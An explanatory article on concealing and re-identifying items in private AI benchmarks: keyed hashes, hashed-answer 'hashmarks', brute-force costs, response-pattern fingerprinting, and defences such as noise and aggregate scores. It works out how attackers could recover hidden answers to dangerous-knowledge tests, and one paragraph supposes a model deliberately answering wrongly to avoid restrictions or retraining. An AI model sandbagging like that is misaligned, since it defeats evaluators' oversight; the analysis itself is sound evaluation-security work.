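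The statement also describes harms that do not require anyone to guess. In a 2015 case, the commission alleged that the company Nomi tracked shoppers using hashes of their phones' identifying numbers. Each hash stayed the same, so it could still single out a person on every visit. In a later case, the commission alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertising. A developer with logs of the test prompts is in a similar position to Facebook, because it already has the information that the hash was supposed to hide.

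### Five ways to make the codes

| Scheme | What the evaluator publishes for an item | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Digest of the identifier or text | Anyone who can list the likely inputs |
| Public salt | Digest of salt and input, with the salt | Anyone who can list the likely inputs |
| Secret salt | Digest of salt and input | Anyone who has the salt, or can guess it, and can list the likely inputs |
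| Keyed hash | HMAC of the input | Anyone who has the key, or can guess it, and can list the likely inputs |
| Random identifier | A random code, recorded in a private lookup table | Anyone who has the table |

The first two schemes offer almost no secrecy for serial numbers, but a plain hash is still useful when secrecy is not the aim. For example, *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether software can detect harmful instruction packages for AI agents, provides checksums for source material that it could not republish because of redistribution limits. These checksums are digests that let people who obtain the original elsewhere confirm that they have the same file, which would be impossible if computing the digests required a secret key.

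A secret salt of 128 random bits prevents guessing as well as a key of the same length does. HMAC is still preferable, partly because programmers are used to storing salts next to digests, as password systems do. A colleague who sees "salt" in the code may publish the value without realizing it must stay secret. Placing a secret salt in front of the input and hashing once with SHA-256 also has a technical weakness. Someone who has a full digest and knows the combined length of the salt and input can compute a valid digest for a longer input without knowing the salt. This rarely matters for identifiers, but HMAC prevents it with almost no extra work.

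Random identifiers are not derived from the questions, so nobody can calculate one from the other. The evaluator draws a random code for each question, checks that no two codes are the same, and records each question and its code in a table. For the taxi data, Pandurangan recommended either this or encrypting each number with a secret key. *Multimodal examination answer data with expert-designed Outcome-Based Education rubrics for criterion-level assessment* (2026) describes a similar procedure for scanned exam answers. The researchers shuffled the numbers from 0 to 484 among 485 records and gave the files random names. They then checked that the numbers and names were unique and that each record still pointed to the right file. They warned that the scans might still contain identifying text or logos.

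Random identifiers need a lookup table that grows with the benchmark, and losing it makes it hard to match new results to old codes. With a keyed hash such as HMAC, two teams that share the key can produce the same codes independently. Random identifiers work well for a small benchmark run by one team, while HMAC is easier for a large one that several teams use. An evaluator who will never need to return to the original items can delete the lookup table, so no secret remains that could leak.

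European guidance on personal data also favours schemes with a secret. It defines pseudonymisation as replacing direct identifiers in a way that someone with extra information can reverse. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) gives a lookup table and a secret key as examples of that information. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the Board's draft guidelines call for encryption or keyed one-way functions, such as HMAC, with enough randomness in the secret, but also allow lookup tables.

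Newer draft guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), explains that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The guidelines cite a case in which the EU's highest court considered whether a press release contained personal data. Because press releases are meant for journalists, the court took into account what an investigative journalist could find out, not only what an average reader could.

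These rules protect people, so they do not apply to a question about rivers, but the same reasoning helps an evaluator decide whether a hashed identifier hides a question well enough. Model developers will see a public score table as well as casual readers, so the evaluator should consider what a developer with prompt logs could do with the table.

The EDPB also proposes three tests for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate a record, link it to other data, or infer something from it. Data that fail a test need further analysis but may still be anonymous. A coded score table would need that analysis even with a perfect key, because every question still has its own row and someone may recognise the question from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

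### One secret for every release, or a new one each time

Suppose the evaluator tests a fourth model, Elm, six months later. If the new release uses the same key, readers can add Elm's column to the old table and see whether Elm got 48ce15af right. Researchers can also follow individual items over many years.

But readers can also combine other details about an item in the releases. The first might label 48ce15af "rivers", and the second might include the fact that its answer has five letters. Each detail reveals little alone, but together they suggest a river such as the Volga.

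Evans faced this problem with data from two services. The first dataset identified participants by serial number and otherwise contained only their age, gender and questionnaire scores. The researchers planned further releases covering some of the same people, and someone who matched the files by serial number might have recognised a participant. Evans therefore recommends hashing the identifiers with a different key for every dataset.

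If an evaluator uses a new key for each release, readers cannot directly join results from different releases. Republishing the older models' results under the new codes would restore the comparison but weaken the separation between releases. If both releases contain identical columns for Ash, Birch and Cedar, readers can match many rows by their scores. A new key therefore works best when the releases have no models in common.

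An evaluator could compromise between one permanent key and a new key for every file by keeping the same key for a fixed period, such as a year, or by using one key for the public and another for approved researchers. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* recommends using different pseudonyms for outside recipients than for internal work, which limits the damage from a breach unless the key leaks too.

Deriving the key for each release from one master key can make the keys easier to manage. The evaluator uses the master key to apply HMAC to a label such as "public, 2026", and the result is the key for that release. Someone who obtains one release's key cannot work out the others without the master key, which would let them calculate every key.

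### When a secret leaks

A leaked key turns a keyed hash into a hash with a public salt. Anyone can then test guesses against every table that used that key. Changing the key protects later releases, but not tables that people have already downloaded.

How much this exposes depends on what the evaluator hashed. If it was serial numbers, an attacker can recover them all instantly, but they mean little to someone without the benchmark. If it was question text, an attacker can confirm any question they guess correctly, but unusual questions may stay hidden. In either case, someone who has the questions can match them to the published rows. A leaked lookup table removes the need for guessing because it lists the item behind each code.

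People who have the questions should therefore not automatically have the key. A contractor who writes items for Quiz-6 doesn't need to know which row of the public table belongs to each one. Evans suggests keeping the key or lookup table somewhere safe, probably with the original data. This is convenient, but it means a single breach can expose everything. The legal definition of pseudonymisation that ICTRecht quotes requires the extra information to be kept separately.

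Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* lists further precautions, including storing secrets in dedicated hardware, limiting access to authorised staff, and logging and limiting requests. Limiting requests matters because an employee who can ask a system to hash anything could submit all 10,000 serial numbers and copy down the codes without seeing the key.

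In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat uses a key to protect the questions as well as their labels. Ten public programs generate the questions, each from a number called a seed. Anyone can run the programs, so the seeds have to stay secret. Nusrat derives them from a 32-byte key with HMAC. The key never appears in item identifiers, run records or logs, and the seeds don't appear in the identifiers either. Someone who worked out the program and difficulty level behind a hashed identifier would still not know the values in the question.

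If the test items leak, Nusrat can choose a new key and generate a new set. Most evaluators of dangerous knowledge cannot recover so easily. For handwritten prompts such as BioTIER's, a new key would change the codes but not the leaked prompts.

### Hashed identifiers in AI evaluations

Few AI evaluations document a scheme for disguising item identifiers. Of those that do, *MedPhysBench* is the clearest example. Other projects use related methods for different purposes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small language models, stores a hash of each prompt in place of its text. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, uses readable identifiers that show the risk domain and scenario.

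Shared formats for evaluation results mostly use identifiers to organise items rather than hide them. The format in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives every item a unique identifier but also requires the item's content. A benchmark with private questions would need a placeholder for that content or a change to the format.

The format that Batzner and colleagues propose includes a "sample_hash" field, a digest of the question and reference answer. Everyone calculates it in the same way, so people can use it to recognise the same item in different collections. For private questions this is a weakness, because anyone can check a guess against the hash. Including the answer makes guessing only slightly harder when the answer is yes or no, since a developer with logs of the prompts could try both. For a private test, an evaluator could fill the field with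 a keyed hash instead, but the codes would then match only those of other evaluators who have the same key.

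## Publishing questions with hashed answers

An evaluator can also leave the questions readable and hash only the answers. Anyone can ask a model the questions and check its answers, but nobody can read the answer key. Bricman proposed this in 2023 and called such a benchmark a hashmark. The idea comes from websites that store only digests of their users' passwords. When someone logs in, the site hashes the password they typed and compares the result with the stored digest.

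Hashed answers are meant to let people measure what they or their models already know about a dangerous subject without teaching them anything new. This is hard, because someone who guesses correctly can use the digest to confirm the guess and so learn the answer.

### From the experts' answers to a public test

The protocol needs several experts and an auditor, who assembles the benchmark.

1. **Experts write questions and hash the answers.** They use each question as the salt for its answer. For quiz-006, the hash input would combine "What is the longest river in Europe?" with "Volga". The expert sends the auditor the readable question and the digest.
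2. **Other experts answer the same questions.** The auditor sends each expert everyone else's questions without the digests. The experts leave a question blank if they are unsure, hash their other answers in the same way, and send back the results.
3. **The auditor compares the digests.** Questions with too few answers go first, followed by those on which the digests disagree.
4. **The auditor publishes the remaining questions and their digests.** To test Birch, a developer asks it the questions, hashes each answer with the question as salt, and counts the matches.

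The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading any of their answers. If three experts all write "Volga", their digests are identical. But if they write "Volga", "the Volga" and "Volga River", the digests look unrelated, and the auditor can't tell a difference in wording from a real disagreement. The experts need to settle on a format beforehand, and anyone who later tests a model has to follow it exactly.

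The agreement rule also favours knowledge that several experts share. *World-Class Biology*, a test described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), has 70 questions that require expertise only a few people have. Many such questions might not get enough answers to pass the third step.

### Answers with only one correct form

Bricman wants answers to be "obscure, yet unambiguous", the latter because changing one character of an answer changes its whole digest. One suggestion is to ask for a chemical's standard name, and another is to ask for its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Even SMILES needs a rule for which version to use, since "CCO" and "OCC" are both valid ways to write ethanol.

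Rigid marking also affects ordinary benchmarks. Stanford University (2025) described a test whose key gave "$5" as the answer and whose marking program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In one comparison, revising faulty benchmarks moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with a stray dollar sign, which the developers removed before marking to avoid underestimating the model.

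People can find such mistakes by comparing the responses with the answer key. A hashmark has no readable key, so if every model fails the same question, the auditor has to go back to the experts.

Free-form answers don't fit the scheme. Two people who explain why a tomato is a fruit will almost never choose the same words, and even a small difference in wording produces a different hash. Evaluators usually mark such answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. For World-Class Biology, Beam's developers had a jury of models judge whether each answer was correct, which the jury could not have done from a hash.

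### The price of a guess

Answers in a hashmark must be obscure because attackers can hash their guesses and check them against the published hashes. Websites protect passwords from the same attack with slow hashing, which uses functions designed to need a lot of time or memory. Bricman suggests argon2id, set to make 128 passes over 100 mebibytes of memory, so that one core of an ordinary processor would take about a minute to compute a hash. By comparison, the computer used to reverse the New York taxi codes computed nearly 11 million ordinary hashes a minute.

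The memory requirement also makes it expensive to compute many hashes at once on specialised chips. Hashing speed depends on hardware and software, so an evaluator should measure it on the best equipment an attacker is likely to have. The times below use Bricman's rate, and faster equipment would shorten them.

An honest tester needs one hash per question, whereas an attacker needs one per guess. Hashing a model's answers to 1,000 questions takes about 17 hours on one core, or ten minutes on 100. That is inconvenient but affordable. Unfortunately, the attack is affordable too when the answers come from a short list, as they do in Quiz-6:

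| Item | Candidates to try | Number | Longest search on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiz-001 | National capitals | About 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| quiz-002 | Whole numbers from 3 to 20 | 18 | 18 minutes |
| quiz-003 | Planets | 8 | 8 minutes |
| quiz-004 | Yes and no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| quiz-005 | Years from 1900 to 1999 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| quiz-006 | A list of European rivers | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

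An attacker who knew nothing about geography or history could recover the whole answer key in less than a day.

An attacker can find the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options in at most four minutes. Allowing several correct options helps only a little, since five options have 31 possible combinations and the attacker can try them all in about half an hour. With 10,000 candidates, such as a long list of chemical names, the search takes up to a week on one core but less than two hours on 100. If a core costs five US cents an hour to rent, the search costs about $8. A million candidates would take nearly two years on one core and about a week on 100.

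Because the question serves as a public salt, attackers have to start again for each question, but attacking any one question takes no longer than it would without the salt. Using the question as a salt also means that the auditor cannot correct a typo in a published question without asking the experts for a new digest.

Several established tests of dangerous knowledge use formats that a hashmark cannot protect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer who describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark as a set of multiple-choice questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has a version in which several options can be correct, and World-Class Biology uses rubrics. An evaluator could turn a multiple-choice question into a short-answer one, but only if the answer has a single accepted wording.

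### When a model supplies the guesses

A language model can make the search much shorter by putting the most likely candidates first. If the right answer is among its top 20 out of 10,000, the attacker finds it within 20 minutes instead of spending up to a week. The model can also produce the candidates, so the attacker doesn't need a list.

Suppose Cedar has a 3% chance of answering a particular question correctly on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Hashing all 100 answers takes at most an hour and 40 minutes on one core. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake, but repeated answers leave fewer candidates to hash.

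Publishing the digest can make an unreliable model a useful source for an attacker, who can check the model's conflicting answers against the digest to find the right one. Without the digest, the attacker would have no easy way to choose between them.

Bricman acknowledges this weakness and says that only slow hashing and salting reduce it. The paper argues that a hashmark only needs to make the search harder than other ways of getting the answer. It also argues that a model which finds the answer in a few attempts already has some of the knowledge, unlike a program that tries every string of letters. The second point is fair as a claim about what counts as knowledge, but it shouldn't reassure an evaluator much, because someone with 20 plausible answers to a dangerous question still gains a lot from learning which one is right.

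Models have become much better at this kind of question since 2023. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring over 90% on older tests. The exam's questions are similar to those a hashmark needs, with clear, checkable answers that people can't quickly find online. Early models did badly, but by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* results page with 55.5%.

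For more than half of such questions, an attacker with a model that good might therefore need to compute only one hash. The comparison is imperfect because the exam covers academic subjects and includes some multiple-choice questions. Models may also refuse to answer dangerous questions, although some refused very few in the BioTIER tests.

Publishing hashed answers makes it hard to choose good questions. If no model comes close to the answer, the digest is fairly safe, but every model scores zero and the test can't distinguish between them. Once models occasionally get the answer right, the question becomes useful for measuring progress but also much easier to attack. The evaluator cannot withdraw digests that people have already downloaded, so a question that was safe in 2023 may not be safe now.

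Bricman was less worried that someone would use a hashmark to train a model, because each answer is either right or wrong and the developer gets no signal that the model is getting closer. This argument has also weakened, since developers now routinely train models on mathematics and programming with right-or-wrong rewards. The slow hash would still hinder them, because training requires very many checks.

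### Hiding the important questions

Even if nobody recovers an answer, the readable questions are still an attention hazard. Bricman adds that hiding the answers could make people more determined to find them (the Streisand effect). Some might be security enthusiasts who want to show they can break the scheme. For some subjects, the question itself would reveal too much, however well the evaluator protected the answer.

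One proposed remedy is to mix the sensitive questions with many decoys, which are less important questions that waste an attacker's time. The idea is modeled on leaked password databases, where attackers have to divide their effort among millions of accounts, few of which are worth much. If 100 sensitive questions are mixed with 900 decoys, and each question has 10,000 possible answers, searching them all takes 100 cores about ten weeks, compared with one week for the sensitive questions alone.

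The price is a less informative score. When only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% and miss every one of them, or score 10% by getting only those right. Bricman considers these cases extremely unlikely, but less extreme ones also cause trouble:

| Model | Decoys correct | Sensitive questions correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Birch | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |

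Birch has far more knowledge of the dangerous subject, yet the scores are identical. The evaluator could keep a private list of the sensitive questions and ask developers for their question-by-question results, but developers could then no longer interpret their own scores without help.

Decoys also work only if attackers can't recognise them. An expert may see immediately which questions are real, and a capable model could sort all 1,000 in minutes. So the decoys have to closely resemble the real questions, which makes them harder to write and more likely to be hazardous themselves.

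Another remedy is to release the questions in stages. The evaluator encrypts the second batch and derives the decryption key from the answers to the first. In Quiz-6, a tester might have to join the first three answers into "Canberra6Mercury" and hash the result with the salt "stage2" to unlock the other three questions. In principle, people who don't know the first answers can't read the later questions.

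Joining the answers adds little security if each first-stage answer also has its own published digest, because an attacker can then recover the answers one by one. Three answers with 10,000 candidates each would take at most 30,000 guesses, rather than the trillion needed to try every combination. Leaving out the separate digests would prevent this, but then a tester who failed to unlock the next stage would not know which answer was wrong.

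Staging can also lead a developer to underestimate how dangerous a model is, because a model that gets one early question wrong may never see later ones that it could answer. Bricman points out that the method adds complexity and concentrates attention on the first batch, which makes the decoys less effective. Anyone who unlocks a later batch can also post it online.

Disguising the questions themselves is harder, because the model has to understand them. Bricman considers rewriting them so that models can read them but people can't, and notes that a model might be able to translate them back.

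### False reports and hidden knowledge

A hashmark doesn't prove that a developer has reported its score honestly, so a developer could hide a worrying result or falsely claim a perfect one. Outsiders can repeat the test only once the model is public. In its original form, the scheme is therefore useful mainly to people who want to know what their own models can do. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, might eventually solve this problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues have since applied them to mathematics benchmarks in *P⁴Bench*.

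The model may also give a wrong answer even when it has the right information, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that people liked over accurate ones. A more advanced model might do this deliberately to avoid restrictions or retraining. Bricman suggests techniques that read or alter a model's internal activity, but expects them to become less effective if models learn to deceive their developers. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, and hashing the answers does not affect it.

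### Use since 2023

Bricman's company, Straumli, was "already using" hashmarks by January 2024, according to Bricman's *Towards AI safety infrastructure talk and outline*, which gives no results or details. There appears to be no public hashmark on a dangerous subject and no published attempt to break one.

Researchers have mentioned the idea but haven't developed it much. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as one possible way to prevent contamination and suggests that others develop it. Hashing the answers could help prevent contamination even when the questions are harmless, because a developer that accidentally collected the page would get the questions and digests but not the answers. This protection would end once someone posted the answers elsewhere.

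Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite Bricman only to show that test sets may contain harmful information. They suggest a trusted intermediary, other cryptographic methods and secure hardware. Trask and colleagues use secure hardware to run the test in an isolated environment that sends the evaluator only aggregate results, so the evaluator does not have to publish the questions.

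## Re-identifying questions from response patterns and metadata

Hashing a question's identifier or answer does not hide the results published beside the hash. Suppose a reader has the six Quiz-6 questions and the coded score table, but not the key. The reader puts each question to Ash, Birch and Cedar again and marks the answers. Only Birch correctly names the longest river in Europe, and only row 48ce15af has that pattern, so the row must be quiz-006. The reader can identify four of the six rows this way. The other two belong to the hexagon and planet questions, which all three models answered correctly, so the reader can't tell which row is which.

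A reader can identify a question from the pattern of which models answered it correctly, without reversing the hash, so a stronger key does not prevent this. An evaluator can estimate the risk before publishing from the number of models, their accuracy and the other details in each row.

### How many models give a question away

Assume that a reader has 1,000 candidate questions, one of which is behind a given row. Every model gets each question right with the same probability p, independently of the other models. For a wrong candidate, a model's result agrees with the published one if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². With n models, the expected number of wrong candidates that match the whole row is about

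1,000 × (p² + (1 − p)²)ⁿ

| Models | Chance matches at 50% accuracy | Chance matches at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 371 |
| 10 | 1 | 137 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 19 |
| 50 | Less than a trillionth | 0.05 |

If 20 models each have 50% accuracy, a matching question is almost certainly the right one. At 90% accuracy, the reader still has about 19 other matching questions to rule out. The same is true at 10% accuracy, because nearly all the models then get a typical question wrong instead of right.

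Individual rows can differ widely from these averages. With 20 models at 90% accuracy, about 12% of rows show every model right, and each of those rows has about 122 chance matches. But about a third of rows contain three or more wrong answers, and each of those has fewer than 0.2 chance matches. An evaluator who looked only at the average of 19 would miss how exposed these rows are.

A longer list of candidates makes the questions only a little harder to identify. A reader with a million candidates instead of 1,000 needs results from ten more models at 50% accuracy, or 35 more at 90%, to keep the number of chance matches the same.

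Publishing the option each model chose, not just whether it was right, makes a question much easier to re-identify from its response pattern. With ten models at 50% accuracy, the expected number of chance matches falls from about one using right-or-wrong results to about 0.004 using the chosen letters in a four-option test, assuming the correct letters are evenly distributed and models pick each wrong option equally often.

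Rerunning the models is also cheap. Chen (2026) spent about $111 on the part of *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that compared 67 models on hard mathematics and science questions.

### Models that fail together

Real models' results are correlated, mainly because some questions are harder than others for all of them. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model has an 80% chance of getting an easy one right and a 20% chance of getting a hard one right. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the expected number of chance matches with 20 models rises from 0.001 to about 0.2. The correlation between any two models' results is 0.36 in this example. Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 current models on two sets of questions.

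In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were right on 290 questions and wrong on 51. For independent models of that accuracy, the formula predicts that each question's pattern of right and wrong answers will match about 6 others by chance, but those two groups alone raise the average to at least 86.

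Kohli calculates that the nine models' votes contain only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. A publisher should not replace nine with 2.2 in the formula, because 2.2 measures how useful a majority vote is. The remaining 659 questions can still have many different response patterns, some of them unique.

Some rows stay identical even when more models are added. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, all 21 models answered the same 31 of 380 questions correctly. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found that 29 models all failed the same 85 of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This kind of matching can't tell the questions within each group apart unless someone adds a model that gets some right and others wrong.

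Some models' result columns are nearly copies of others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, from Google and Writer, that agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links them. Publishing the second model's results in such a case adds little identifying information, so counting columns can overstate the risk of re-identification.

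### Answers that change between runs

Models often pick their words partly at random, so the reader's results will differ from the evaluator's even when the reader has identified the right question. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, does not remove the problem. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small models gave consistent answers to only about 50% to 80% of multiple-choice questions, often at low temperatures. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) cites another study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of five hosted models, even at temperature 0.

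If each result has a 10% chance of changing between the two runs, the right question matches a 20-model row exactly only 12% of the time, so the reader has to allow some mismatches. A reader who allows three will find the right question 87% of the time, but at 50% accuracy will also match about 1.3 wrong ones. With 50 independent models, the reader can allow ten mismatches, find the right question 99% of the time and expect only 0.01 wrong ones. Randomness raises the number of models needed, but readers can still identify questions from a large table.

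The reader can run each model several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends averaging for comparisons between models, where randomness between runs typically matters more than which questions the test includes. Averaging helps the reader less if the published table records only one run. If the evaluator also averages and publishes a result such as "7 out of 10 correct" in each cell, both sets of results are steadier and easier to match.

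Differences in format and marking also make it harder for a reader to re-identify questions from response patterns. When Chen replaced a faulty marking program, one model's accuracy changed by 26 percentage points. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the labels on answer options but kept their wording and order. Across 18 open models, only 57% of choices stayed with the same option. An evaluator who publishes the exact settings, as good reporting requires, removes much of this difficulty.

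### What else gives a row away

Every extra column can shorten the list of candidates before the reader compares any scores.

| Detail | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|
| Row order | Line up the rows with the order of the original test |
| Topic label | Discard candidates on other topics |
| Question length | Discard candidates that are too long or too short |
| Token counts | Count the tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, in each candidate and compare |
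| Timestamps | Recover the order of the run or find the request in a log |
| Overlap with a public test | Look up published results instead of running the models |

If 1,000 candidates are spread evenly over 20 topics, a topic label narrows them to 50. The number of chance matches for 20 models at 90% accuracy then falls from 19 to about one. Lengths can narrow the candidates even more. The Quiz-6 questions have 33, 35, 35, 34, 39 and 36 characters, so length alone identifies four of them. The hexagon and planet questions both have 35, but their answers are "6" and "Mercury", so a column of response lengths would probably distinguish them.

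The order of questions can reveal who wrote them. *BioEVAL* numbered its questions alphabetically by contributing laboratory, then by order of submission. If a private test published its rows in the same order, contributors who recognised their own questions could work out which rows came from the laboratories next to theirs in the alphabet.

Timestamps are most useful to a model's developer. If the developer has kept its logs, it can look for a request that arrived at the published time and read the full prompt. Precise timestamps can also reveal the original order of shuffled rows.

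When a private test borrows public questions, a reader may also be able to identify them by matching their response patterns to public results. OpenEval, the public archive built for *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, covers 444 models, with 11 to 252 per dataset. A reader can use its results for this matching where its models and settings overlap with the evaluator's.

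### Confirming a question and discovering one

All these methods require the reader to already have candidate questions. Matching a candidate to a row can confirm that it is in the test, but does not reveal the text of questions the reader has never seen.

Confirming that a known question is in the test can still be valuable. A developer learns which questions in its logs or training data count towards the score, and could train on them. Someone with a leaked list learns whether it is genuine, since a fake list is unlikely to match many rows. For a hazardous test, a match also shows a malicious reader which models can answer that question.

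A reader without candidate questions to compare with the row learns much less. The row shows how difficult the question was for these models, but usually little about its subject. In their study of Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main response patterns, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulated data where subject made no difference.

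The row can, however, reveal the answer. Luo and colleagues examined Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic questions. One model, BgGPT, was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite results. Anyone who knew about either pattern could work out the answer key from that model's column without seeing a question. Few models are so lopsided, but an evaluator can check for them by comparing each model's accuracy for each possible answer.

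A reader could also invent candidate questions and test them, much like guessing the input to a hash. Unlike hashes, rows can be similar when two questions are nearly the same, so a similar row could mean that a guess is close. But unrelated questions of similar difficulty also produce similar rows, so the resemblance could equally be misleading.

### The Netflix precedent

There appears to be no published case of anyone re-identifying hidden AI test questions from a score table. Few evaluators publish coded tables, so perhaps nobody has tried. The best-known precedent involves films.

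In 2006, Netflix released more than 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but left the ratings and dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed how someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could find the rest. The program compared the known ratings with every record and gave more weight to rarely rated films. It accepted the best match only if that match was clearly ahead of the second best, which also helped it recognise when the subscriber was not in the data.

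Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. With dates accurate to three days, two ratings were enough for 68%. The researchers also compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and found two very strong matches, one of which was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. That sample was too small to show how many IMDb users were identifiable.

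The percentages don't apply to score tables. Each subscriber had rated a small selection from thousands of films, and which films they chose helped identify them. In a score table, every model normally answers every question, and each cell is only a 1 or a 0. The weighting still applies, because a strong model's failure on a question that every other model got right narrows the search more than another correct answer would.

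Netflix had also kept some ratings secret to test the contestants' programs, much like an answer key, and identifying subscribers could reveal them. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that knowing the true ratings for just over 1% of subscribers would reduce a contestant's error by 1%, roughly the gap between first and twentieth place at the time.

### Certifying how many candidates remain

An evaluator can attack its own table before release. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, developed a way to turn such a test into a statistical guarantee. They applied it to texts about people, but a simple version for score tables would work like this:

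1. **Specify the attack.** The evaluator decides which models the attacker can run, how often, and which candidate questions and metadata the attacker has.
2. **Run it on a sample of rows.** For each row, the attack ranks the candidates from best to worst match. The evaluator notes the rank of the right question.
3. **Set a cutoff.** With 99 sample rows and a confidence level of 95%, the evaluator sorts the 99 ranks and takes the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 12.
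4. **Apply it to other rows.** The top 12 candidates for a new row will include the right question at least 95% of the time on average, provided that the new rows resemble the sample.

The evaluator can then withhold the table if the number of remaining candidates is below a preset minimum. Huang and colleagues' main method uses the attacker's estimated probabilities instead of ranks, so the number can vary between texts.

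Their results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. For a set of 1,268 court records, an attacker with only basic metadata typically could not rule out anyone at 95% confidence, while an attacker with keywords from each case typically had one candidate left. When the published text also left out indirect clues, the attacker with keywords typically had four candidates left, or 19 at 99% confidence.

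Some records can be identified even when many candidates typically remain. The attacker who typically could not rule anyone out still guessed correctly 5.2% of the time, about 66 times as often as random guessing would. An evaluator should therefore also check how often the attacker's top guess is right, and examine the rows with the most unusual patterns separately.

The guarantee covers only the attack the evaluator specified. In one test on blog posts, Huang and colleagues set the cutoff for an attacker with ten known posts per author, then gave the attacker only one. The remaining candidates included the right author 83.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The guarantee also weakens if the right candidate may be missing from the attacker's list.

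The guarantee does not cover future attacks either. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (Bun, Carmosino and colleagues, 2025) points out that a more sophisticated attack may succeed where a standard one has failed.

### Defences and their costs

Shuffling the rows is the easiest defence. It hides the original order, as sorting by a random-looking code already does, but leaves every fingerprint intact. Shuffling each model's column separately would destroy the fingerprints, but readers could then learn only each model's total.

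Coarser labels remove more useful information. Merging 20 equally common topics into four raises the number of chance matches for 20 models at 90% accuracy from about one to about five, but readers can no longer see which of the original topics a model does poorly on. Publishers can group lengths and token counts into broad bands or omit them, and most readers need only the date of a run.

Publishing results for fewer models weakens the fingerprint. If models' results are independent and accuracy is 50%, going from 20 models to ten raises the expected number of chance matches from 0.001 to one. However, readers can compare fewer models, and the protection vanishes if a second release contains the other ten under the same question codes. Leaving out models that outsiders can run helps most, because results for a model that nobody else can use are much harder to reproduce, although its developer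 may still be able to.

Adding random errors is another possibility. Differential privacy is a formal way of doing this that limits how much changing one record can affect what gets published. In *REAEDP*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested it on public data tables and found that attempts to link records moved closer to random guessing as the privacy setting became stricter.

An evaluator could flip 10% of the cells in a score table at random. A model with 90% accuracy would then appear to have 82%. Readers who know the flip rate can correct the average, but they can't trust any individual cell. This much noise may still not prevent re-identification, since the results of 50 independent models can identify a question even when 10% of them don't match.

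Publishing only the share of models that got a question right (an item statistic) gives stronger protection than publishing the full row. Twenty models can produce more than a million different rows but only 21 shares. At 50% accuracy, about 125 of 1,000 candidates would match on the share by chance, compared with 0.001 on the full row.

Readers can still see which questions are hard, but they can't compare two models question by question, so small differences are harder to detect. In Wang's example of a 164-question programming test, the gap between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when the questions aren't matched. Matching them reduces this to 8, and also averaging repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

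Evaluators may also want to publish each item's discrimination, which measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A value such as 0.8431 can be almost as distinctive as the row of responses it was calculated from, so it is safer to round it to one decimal place or report only "high", "medium" or "low".

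## Reporting only aggregate scores

If even a rounded statistic for each item reveals too much, an evaluator can publish only totals, but must still choose how finely to divide them. Quiz-6 allows four levels of detail, because two of its items are about geography (Australia's capital and Europe's longest river) and four are about other subjects.

| Published score | Quiz-6 results | What readers can't see |
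|---|---|---|
| One score for everything | 67% | Differences between models and between subjects |
| By category | Geography 50%, other subjects 75% | Which models know geography |
| By model | Ash 83%, Birch 67%, Cedar 50% | That Birch beats Ash at geography |
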